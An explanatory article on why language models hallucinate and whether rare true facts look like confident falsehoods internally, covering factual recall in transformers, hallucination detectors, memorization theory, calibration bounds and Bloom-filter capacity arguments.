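# Whether rare true facts and confident falsehoods look alike inside a language model

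## Rare facts, confident falsehoods and the detectors meant to tell them apart

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and the model picks up facts in the process. It also produces false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. Researchers call this error hallucination and have built many detectors to catch it. Some detectors examine the model's internal computations, while others ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

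Detectors of this sort rely on signs that tend to accompany error, without looking anything up. The model may have little information about the subject, its answers may vary, or the answer may depend on a single training document. A true but obscure fact can come with all of these signs. No general principle gives the year a student hacking contest began, so a model either has the date in its weights or has to guess. But some false answers come with none of the signs.

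### How a model stores and recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises every list at every layer. The list at a given layer and word position is a hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the revision as a sum:

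$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention part, which moves information between positions, and $m$ comes from its feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. The model converts the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, but it computes new hidden states for each text.

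Geva and colleagues traced what happens when a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of the name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the final position. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the name's hidden state. When they blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, only on questions the models answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model makes an error.

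Exactly where the facts are stored is less settled. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) placed them in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and tested this by editing the weights of one such layer to link the Space Needle with Paris. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for feed-forward storage strong, but Geva and colleagues found that attention weights often hold links between subjects and attributes too. Either way, the space is finite. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and reckons that a founding year takes about 9 bits even after the model has narrowed it to a plausible era.

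A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from answers already labeled true or false, then fit the classifier (often just a weighted sum with a cut-off) to predict the label. A successful probe shows that the hidden states of the two groups differ, but the difference it detects may not be truth. If most of the true answers concern famous people and most of the false ones concern obscure people, a probe that detects only fame will score very well. A familiarity signal is a pattern in hidden states that tracks how much the model has learned about the subject, whether or not its answer is true. Much of the dispute over detectors is about whether they detect anything more than this signal.

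### Four kinds of answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) use the common, true statement "Dante was born in Florence" as their example of a fact whose supporting documents they can count in the training data.

The statement "USTC Hackergame started in 2014" is true and, as far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, rare. The Linux user group at Li's university runs the contest, and Li has asked new models about it for years. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same question with nineteen genuine titles from the 2023 edition. Nothing in the style of the two answers showed which titles were real.

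Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination. They call "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" an associated hallucination. Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago occur together so often in training text that the model links them strongly. Their example of an unassociated hallucination is "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", where the model has no information about Brenda Johnston and guesses a plausible city.

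Real errors don't always divide neatly into errors by association and guesses. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something better known than the correct answer, and in 20% to 40% it named something that occurs with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer does. A model that names a film's producer when asked for its director is making an error by association, while one that names a more famous director is closer to guessing, though with a bias toward famous names.

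A confident falsehood is a false answer that the model gives as high a probability, or repeats as consistently, as a fact it knows. The Chicago answer is the most obvious candidate, but guesses can be confident falsehoods too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) collected 500 wrong answers to which Mistral-7B gave a probability of at least 0.95, and 320 of them came from a set of questions about obscure subjects.

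### Rare facts that a model stored and rare facts that it didn't

A model may never store a rare fact from its training data, or it may store the fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate the two failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they give the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and sample eight responses. A second version ends the passage with a question. A fact counts as stored if most responses to either version are correct. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two in each direction. A fact counts as recalled if the model answers each of the four correctly in most of its responses.

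Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts (those from the least-read fifth of pages) and 99.5% of the popular ones (those from the most-read fifth). When it had to answer without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones, or about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. The recall test was much stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the difference between storage and recall, but rare and popular facts faced the same tests, so the comparison between them is still valid. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20.1 percentage points.

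When a detector flags a correct answer, the flag is reasonable if the model never stored the fact and guessed, but it discards knowledge if the model did store the fact. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside the model. In the confident errors that *The Alignment Paradox* examined, the true answer had a median rank of 42 among Mistral-7B's candidate next tokens when the subject was obscure, compared with 6 when it was common. For obscure subjects, more than 34% of the true answers were missing from the top 100. The model seems never to have stored these obscure facts, but Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the right passage might still have brought out some of the answers.

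Researchers have long known that language models are less accurate on rarer facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions graded by Wikipedia page views. Three models scored between 15% and 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions, and the strongest of the three was a version of GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. As that count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model, rose from 25% to above 55%. They also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the link is probably causal.

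Newer models stay accurate on rarer facts than older ones did, but their accuracy still falls as facts get rarer, and how steep the fall looks depends on what counts as rare. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew questions from web pages that a quality filter had rejected, and the three strongest models failed outright on only 2% to 3%. But an obscure page can contain a well-known fact, and one of those questions is about Mother Teresa's date of birth. On the hardest of Li's seven tiers, the best models score about 22% to 28%, partly because questions were placed in that tier for having defeated a leading model. Calderon and colleagues' figures fall in between, though their rare facts come from Wikipedia, which leaves out many more obscure ones.

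A model's accuracy can also fall without a larger share of its statements being false. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured both how much of the available information about a subject a model produced (recall) and how much of what it produced was correct (precision). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.242 on the least popular subjects and 0.387 on the most popular, but its precision barely differed, at 0.757 and 0.792. On obscure subjects, that model mostly just produced less information. DeepSeek V3.2 was less precise on obscure subjects, at 0.512 compared with 0.630 on popular ones. A detector that treats obscurity as a sign of falsehood would therefore make more mistakes on GPT-5.4 than on DeepSeek V3.2.

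### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition of what it is for a model to memorize one training example. Take example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, and let $h$ be the trained model:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without } i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a single web page gives the Hackergame date. Someone trains 100 models with the page and 100 without it, and 80 of the first group answer "2014", compared with 5 of the second. The score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. For a page giving Dante's birthplace, the score would be near zero, because thousands of other pages contain the fact and both groups would do about equally well. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling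 an example memorized, and proves that accurate learning can require memorizing examples of kinds that occur only once.

Suppose the page had the year wrong and said 2011. If 80 of the models trained with it answer "2011", and 3 of the models trained without it do, the score is 0.77. The formula takes the label $y_i$ from the training data and has no term for whether it is true. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, likewise found that the highest-scoring examples in collections of labelled images were a mixture of unusual but valid pictures and mislabelled or freak ones.

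Computing the score by brute force for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang estimated it with a few thousand, training each model on a random 70% of the data and comparing the models trained on an example with those that weren't. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for language models, which replaces the probability of the right label with a measure such as the share of next tokens predicted correctly. Nobody retrains a frontier model thousands of times, so practical methods use proxies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including how often the model gets an example right during training and how sharply its error rises when the weights change slightly. If the model's performance on an item depends heavily on having trained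 on it, a memorization-based detector treats that as a sign that the item is wrong.

### Three meanings of "stability"

Papers on this subject use "stable" for three properties that need not occur together. One is a property of the learning algorithm, which is stable if removing a single example from the training set changes the trained model little. Feldman's score is closely related to this classical notion, and a high score for an example means that the algorithm is unstable at that example.

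Stability-based detectors flag answers that change when the model is sampled again, the question is reworded or context is added. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that some wrong answers give way to the right one under an equivalent wording, while others recur whatever the wording. A stability-based detector can at best catch the first kind.

The last is a property of the hidden state, or of a probe that reads it, and concerns how much changes when a researcher alters the numbers directly. *APEX* (2026), by Cheang and colleagues, turns this into a general method by corrupting hidden states and measuring how much the probabilities for the next word change.

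The Hackergame date shows that the training algorithm can be unstable on a fact even when the finished model's answer is stable. Removing one page from the training data may erase the fact, yet a model trained with that page may answer "2014" every time, however the question is worded. When hidden states are corrupted, an unstable output can even suggest recall rather than guessing, the reverse of the usual reading. Cheang and colleagues found that corrupting the hidden states behind a correctly recalled fact moved the output more than corrupting those behind a guess. A guess depends on very little information in those states, so corrupting them has less effect.

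### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it. Here are ten invented answers, six true and four false:

| Kind of answer | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Common and true | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Rare and true | 0.60, 0.70 |
| False by association | 0.15 |
| False by guessing | 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four false and six true answers make 24 pairs, and the false answer scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. The false alarm rate is the share of true answers that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the six, or 33%. Those two are the only rare facts among the six, so the overall rate hides a split between 0%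 for common facts and 100% for rare ones.

Moving the threshold to 0.75 leaves both rare facts unflagged but misses one more guess. No threshold catches the answer that is false by association without also flagging two of the four common truths, which score higher. The AUROC is 0.5 for separating that answer from the common truths and 0.83 for separating guesses from rare truths.

Whether rare facts and falsehoods look alike inside a model is two questions. The first is whether rare truths resemble guesses about unknown subjects. If they do, a detector discards correct answers, mostly on subjects where the model has little knowledge. The second is whether well-supported truths resemble falsehoods that come from a strong association. If they do, the detector passes errors about subjects that appear thousands of times in the training data, and a user who has seen it catch wrong guesses about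 people like Brenda Johnston has no reason to doubt it on Obama.

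## Why facts seen once have to be memorized

A developer who distrusts memorized facts might try to train a model that memorizes less. If the model then fails to fit the examples it has seen only once, it will be less accurate on new examples than it could have been, and Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the shortfall. The theorem applies to any training procedure, so it doesn't depend on how transformers work.

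### Feldman's argument, with birthdays

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Among photographs of birds, one subpopulation might be a single species seen from below. In factual text, a subpopulation would naturally be everything people write or ask about one fact, such as the year Hackergame started. Each subpopulation has a frequency, the chance that the next example belongs to it. The learner isn't given these frequencies. It trains on $n$ examples and is then tested on examples from the same mixture.

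If the mixture has a long tail of infrequent subpopulations, many of them will contribute exactly one training example, called a singleton (or, in work on hallucination, a monofact). Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, which have a fair chance of appearing at test time. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again, and memorizing those doesn't help. Because one example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, the learner has to memorize every singleton to keep the useful ones.

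Suppose a learner reads 1,000 statements, each giving one person's birthday, and then answers questions about birthdays. Half of all statements and questions concern 500 fairly prominent people, and the other half concern 500,000 obscure ones. (Feldman uses a mixture of this shape as an illustration.)

| | Prominent people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 500,000 |
| Chance that a statement concerns a given person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
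| People who appear exactly once in training | 184 | 500 |
| Share of test questions about those people | 18.4% | 0.05% |

Excluding lucky guesses, a learner that memorizes everything answers 31.7% of the questions correctly, because the rest concern people who never appeared in its training data. A learner that discards singletons keeps only the 132 prominent people who appeared more than once, and scores 13.2%. Almost all of that loss comes from the 184 prominent singletons. Discarding only the 500 obscure people would lower the score by just 0.05 percentage points, but the learner can't identify them.

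The general result is

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in $n$ examples is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. It is also the average share of test questions that the learner loses for each singleton it fails to fit. In the birthday example $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027, and 684 singletons at that price make up the 18.5-point loss.

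Real frequencies usually fall off more smoothly. Feldman works out the case of a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%. The size of this increase depends on the shape of the tail. If every subpopulation were either very common or extremely rare, with no frequencies near $1/n$, ignoring singletons would add almost no error.

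If one in ten of the singleton birthdays is a misprint, the learner should still memorize all of them, because a printed date has a 90% chance of being right and no other date has a chance above 0.03%. Feldman proves that the added error from not fitting a singleton is then multiplied by the margin between the probability of the given label and that of its nearest rival, which here is about 0.9. The best learner therefore stores about 68 false dates along with 616 true ones, with no basis for treating them differently. The learner does better to ignore a misprint of a well-documented birthday, because other statements contradict it.

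Applying the theorem to language also requires assuming that learning one example improves predictions across its whole subpopulation. Feldman proves this for simple methods that copy the nearest known example and for some linear classifiers, and thinks it likely for deep networks. For facts, it would mean that reading a fact on one page helps a model answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall many rare facts that it had stored, which suggests that language models only partly satisfy the assumption. Where they don't, failing to memorize a fact harms their predictions less.

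Feldman's bound also doesn't guarantee that a learner that fits the rare examples will succeed. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) used a simple model of film reviews to calculate the error of a learner that can fit the rare examples and one that can't. Most negative reviews in the model contain negative phrases, but a small share are sarcastic and full of praise. A classifier that can only draw one straight boundary has an error rate of at least about half that share, so about 5% if 10% of negative reviews are sarcastic. If a classifier can set aside a separate region for sarcasm, its error approaches zero as the groups move apart. The sarcastic group has many members with a common pattern, so this result supports the value of spare capacity more than the value of memorizing examples that appear only once.

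### Storing more than the fact

A web page that gives a date also has a layout, a byline and other details that nobody will ask about. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for some tasks, an accurate learner can't keep the useful part and drop the rest.

In one task, each example is a string of $d$ bits from one of many groups. A few bits are the same in every member of a group, and the rest are random. A learner needs several members of a group to see which bits never vary, so if it has only one, it has to memorize nearly all of that example's bits. The other task resembles predicting text. Each group has its own reference string, and a training example shows the beginning of that string up to a random point. The learner is then tested on predicting the next bit from a different point. It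 doesn't know in advance which part of the passage it will need, so it has to memorize all of it.

For both tasks, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all the bits in its training set, including bits irrelevant to the task. Brown and colleagues then trained small classifiers on artificial data for the first task and recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits just by querying the trained models. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), a later paper by Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu, likewise concludes that learners must memorize data when they have a single relevant sample.

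These tasks are stylized, with independent groups. The need to memorize also weakens as data accumulates. Once every group has enough examples, none appears only once, and a far smaller model is enough. For facts that stay rare, however, a model may have to keep traces of individual pages because it has no way to separate the details that matter from the rest. If so, such traces are poor evidence that anything is wrong with what the model learned.

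### What a stable learner loses

The opposite approach is to make the learner stable, so that no single example can change the trained model much. Differential privacy, the best-known formal version, is meant to stop a model from revealing personal data. It requires that changing one training example alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a tiny allowance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

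Feldman shows that if a singleton's answer is unpredictable from the rest of the data, a private learner gets it right with a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of guessing it. For a birthday with 365 possible dates and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 2.72/365, or 0.7%. The model can do hardly better than a blind guess, even though the page with the date was in its training data. For a 50% chance of a right answer, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 5.2.

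Repetition loosens the limit quickly. If a fact occurs in $\ell$ examples, the factor becomes $e^{\ell\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ceiling for a birthday is 41% at five mentions, and at six there is no ceiling. A private learner can therefore learn the birthdays of famous people, who are mentioned often, but almost no one else's.

Smaller groups of people lose more accuracy for the same reason. Feldman compares two equally varied groups, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping the memorization score at 0.5 raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

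*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) had already reported this pattern in experiments. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained image and text classifiers with the standard private method, which caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Accuracy fell much further for underrepresented classes and subgroups. For example, a gender classifier was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. They attribute this to both the capping and the noise, which hurt small and complex groups most. Those groups still had many examples each, so the experiments don't separate the loss of examples seen only once from a general slowing of learning. More recently, *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) included the disparity in a regulator's objective, measuring it as the difference between two classes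 in how much accuracy they lose under private training.

Therefore, if a developer gets rid of suspicious-looking memorization by making training stable in this sense, the model won't know facts that appear only once in its training data and that no pattern predicts.

### Estimating what a model has never seen

Feldman's theorem is about facts a learner has seen. Related work estimates how many facts the learner hasn't seen and uses that estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate.

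The estimate comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item in a series will be new as the number of items seen exactly once so far, divided by the total number of observations. In the birthday example, 684 of the 1,000 statements concern someone mentioned only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 68.4% of future statements will concern someone new. The true figure, from the frequencies in the table, is 68.3%.

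Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, combined this estimate with calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

A model that only repeated its 1,000 training statements would never be wrong about a birthday, as long as they were all true. But it would be badly calibrated. All of its output would concern people it has met, and those people account for only about 32% of future text. To fix this, the model has to move about 68% of its total probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't know which of those are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are false. So it hallucinates, at a rate close to the share of singletons. Kalai and Vempala's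 bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets under an assumption about how evenly truth is spread over unseen statements, is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of singletons} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

They had in mind statements such as who ate what at which restaurant on which day, where false combinations far outnumber true ones. A birthday has only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term alone subtracts 0.82 and leaves almost nothing of the bound. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound also becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless a further assumption about probabilities holds.

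Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a stronger version that covers questions as well as free writing, and allows "I don't know" as an answer. They first show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid, then apply this to facts with no pattern behind them:

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share of singletons} - \frac{2}{\text{wrong answers per question}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

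$N$ is the number of training examples. If a model trains on a billion statements about birthdays and 20% of them are singletons, the corrections are 0.0055 and 0.0050, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false date at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most 20.0% in this case, so the bound is nearly tight.

In this argument, the errors fall on facts that were never in the training data, and the singletons only provide an estimate of how many such facts there are. A model could therefore reproduce every singleton correctly and still satisfy the bound. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear several times, such as the titles of published articles, or about arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. When models invent references anyway,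 there must be another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

### The option of not answering

The bound applies only to calibrated models, and a model doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

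The first stage of training, on a large body of text, pushes models toward calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if their measure of miscalibration isn't zero, the model could predict the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later stages can undo this calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning. Developers could use later stages to teach a model to abstain, but popular benchmarks discourage it. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question,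 such as nine points off when the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. A version of the argument appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

To abstain well, a model has to distinguish between facts it memorized from one appearance in the training data and facts that never appeared there. In the birthday example, a model that answered only when a fact had appeared at least twice would make no errors, but it would answer only 13.2% of the questions, less than half of the 31.7% it could have answered.

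These theorems don't settle whether a model can make that distinction, which is an empirical question. They prove that rare truths have to be memorized, but they don't cover hidden states or imply that a memorized rare truth resembles a guess. Kalai and Vempala cite research that detected hallucinations from language models' weights, probabilities or answers to follow-up questions, and they regard it as consistent with their result. A model that could recognize all its own falsehoods would still produce them if its objective were to predict text.

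### An experiment that varies the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 entries and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem allows a miscalibrated model to have a hallucination rate below the share of singletons.

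A bigram model cannot store a whole entry. It hallucinates by switching from one film to another partway through, so its errors are weak evidence of how a transformer handles a memorized fact. Miao and Kearns therefore also fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with seven attributes each. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less and learned faster.

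The number of training examples was the same throughout, so data with fewer singletons also contained fewer distinct biographies. Some of the improvement may come from the model having less to learn.

Their other intervention avoids this problem because it leaves the share of singletons unchanged. They deliberately made the model overconfident about a small part of the training data by repeating it. When 27.65% of the facts were singletons, showing a random 5% of the examples ten times in the final stage of training cut hallucination in the smaller T5 model by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed near its level before the intervention, while a model without the repetition kept improving slowly. So calibration seems to matter in the way the theorem implies. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination,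 and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

### Rules, isolated facts and the training record

Much of what a model knows isn't isolated. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a model that has learned what a grandmother is can work out that Carol is Alice's. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, split the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

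$$I(W;S) = \underbrace{I(W;\Theta)}_{\text{rules}} + \underbrace{I(W;B\mid\Theta)}_{\text{isolated facts}} + \underbrace{I(W;K\mid\tilde{Z})}_{\text{training record}}$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $W$ is the trained model and $S$ is its training set. $\Theta$ is the set of rules, $B$ is the set of true facts that no rule implies, $\tilde{Z}$ is everything that is true, and $K$ is the selection of truths that appear in the training set. The last part, which Xu and colleagues call excess memorization, is what someone who already knew all the facts could still learn about the training set from the model.

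The Hackergame date is information about the world, so it belongs with the isolated facts. Information about which pages were in the training data belongs to the training record. The memorization score doesn't separate the two, because it would be high for the date even if the model had retained nothing else from the page. A detector that penalizes high scores therefore penalizes knowledge as well as overfitting. In principle, a developer could remove the training record without losing any facts, but Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a learner with one example often can't determine which details to drop.

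All three parts draw on the same limited capacity. Suppose a model accepts every true isolated fact and mistakenly accepts a share $\beta$ of the false alternatives. Xu and colleagues prove that when true facts are a tiny fraction of the possible claims, the model needs at least $\ln(1/\beta)$ nats of information per fact, or about 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1%. Capacity used for rules or the training record is not available for storing these facts. A model can therefore get better at reasoning from rules, show no sign of overfitting, and still be unable to tell isolated facts from falsehoods.

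To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained transformers of several sizes from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. They set the threshold for accepting a claim just low enough to admit every true fact, then counted the false isolated claims that also passed because the model had assigned them at least as high a probability as some true fact. At a fixed model size, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400 let more false claims through, even though the number of isolated facts stayed the same. Adding more examples of facts derived from rules didn't reliably help, and small and medium models generally did best with an intermediate mixture. Both changes affected larger models less.

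The test is hard to pass because one badly learned fact lowers the threshold for every claim. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure the three kinds of information directly, so the experiment supports only the broad outline of their account. But these models had seen every isolated fact during training, so missing data can't explain why false claims passed.

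## Why a model with limited memory gives some falsehoods the confidence of facts

A shortage of memory can make a model confident in falsehoods even when its training data has no gaps. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves this for an idealized model that has read every true fact in its world and is allowed to reject any claim it doesn't recognize. The singleton bounds don't apply to this model, because there are no unseen facts to guess at. But if its memory is too small, the best way to use it is to remember all the facts and give some falsehoods exactly the same score as the facts. The proof generalizes older results about the Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970.

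### The Bloom filter

Burton Howard Bloom devised the Bloom filter to check whether an item is in a set using less memory than a list of the items would take. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. When a program adds an item, several hash functions (formulas that turn any item into a random-looking number) each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check an item later, the program looks at the bits in that item's positions. If any of them is still 0, the item was never added. If they are all 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set the same bits.

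A Bloom filter therefore never rejects a member, but it sometimes accepts an outsider. With 8 bits per member, it accepts about 2% of outsiders. Better designs can accept fewer, but Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that when outsiders vastly outnumber members, a filter that accepts every member and a share $q$ of outsiders needs at least $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per member. With 8 bits, $q$ can't be lower than 1 in 256, or 0.39%.

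A counting argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that with one pattern of bits in its memory, a filter accepts 1 in 256 of all possible items. The probability that it accepts every item in a random set of $n$ is then about $(1/256)^n$. The filter needs a suitable pattern for every set it might have to store, so it needs at least $256^n$ patterns, which takes $\log_2(256^n) = 8n$ bits.

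### Facts as a small random set

Guo and Li treat a language model as a filter that scores claims from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that a claim is true. The claims are all plausible, such as every possible pairing of a person with a birthday, but only a small number are true. The true ones are chosen at random, so knowing whether one claim is true doesn't help predict whether another is. The model trains on all the true claims.

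Two distributions describe how well the model does. $\mu_K$ is the distribution of scores among the facts, and $\mu_N$ is the distribution among the falsehoods. The theorem gives the least memory that can produce a given pair of distributions when there are many facts and they make up a tiny share of all claims:

$$\text{bits per fact} \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

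The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If every fact scores 0.9 and a quarter of the falsehoods also score 0.9, the divergence is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If only 1 falsehood in 256 scores 0.9, it is 8 bits. If no falsehood does, it is infinite. A model therefore needs more memory to give fewer falsehoods the scores that facts receive.

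The proof relies on the model computing its scores from its weights, which means the scores can't carry more information about which claims are true than the weights do. Guo and Li therefore calculate how much information scores with these distributions must carry. As facts become sparser, the amount per fact approaches the KL divergence. They also prove that memory schemes can get arbitrarily close to this minimum, so the bound can't be improved.

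### One score for every fact and for some falsehoods

Which distributions are best depends on how training penalizes errors. Guo and Li use log-loss, the usual penalty for probability estimates. A fact with score $x$ costs $-\ln x$, and a falsehood costs $-\ln(1-x)$, so a confident error is very expensive. One might expect a model that is short of memory to avoid these penalties by giving doubtful claims middling scores. They prove that the cheapest solution is different, and that it is unique. Every fact gets the same score $x^*$. A share $q$ of falsehoods gets exactly $x^*$ too, and all other falsehoods get 0:

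$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}, \qquad \text{bits per fact} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

Here $\varepsilon_K$ is the average penalty on facts and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average penalty on falsehoods. If these are 0.105 and 0.009, every fact and 1 in 256 falsehoods score 0.9.

No falsehood gets a middling score of its own. If some falsehoods scored 0.4 and no fact did, a score of 0.4 would identify a claim as false, so the model could lower it to 0. This would reduce the penalty without using more memory. A falsehood saves memory only when it shares a score with facts. Guo and Li also prove that spreading the facts over several scores is wasteful, so the facts all get one score, and any falsehood scored above 0 shares it.

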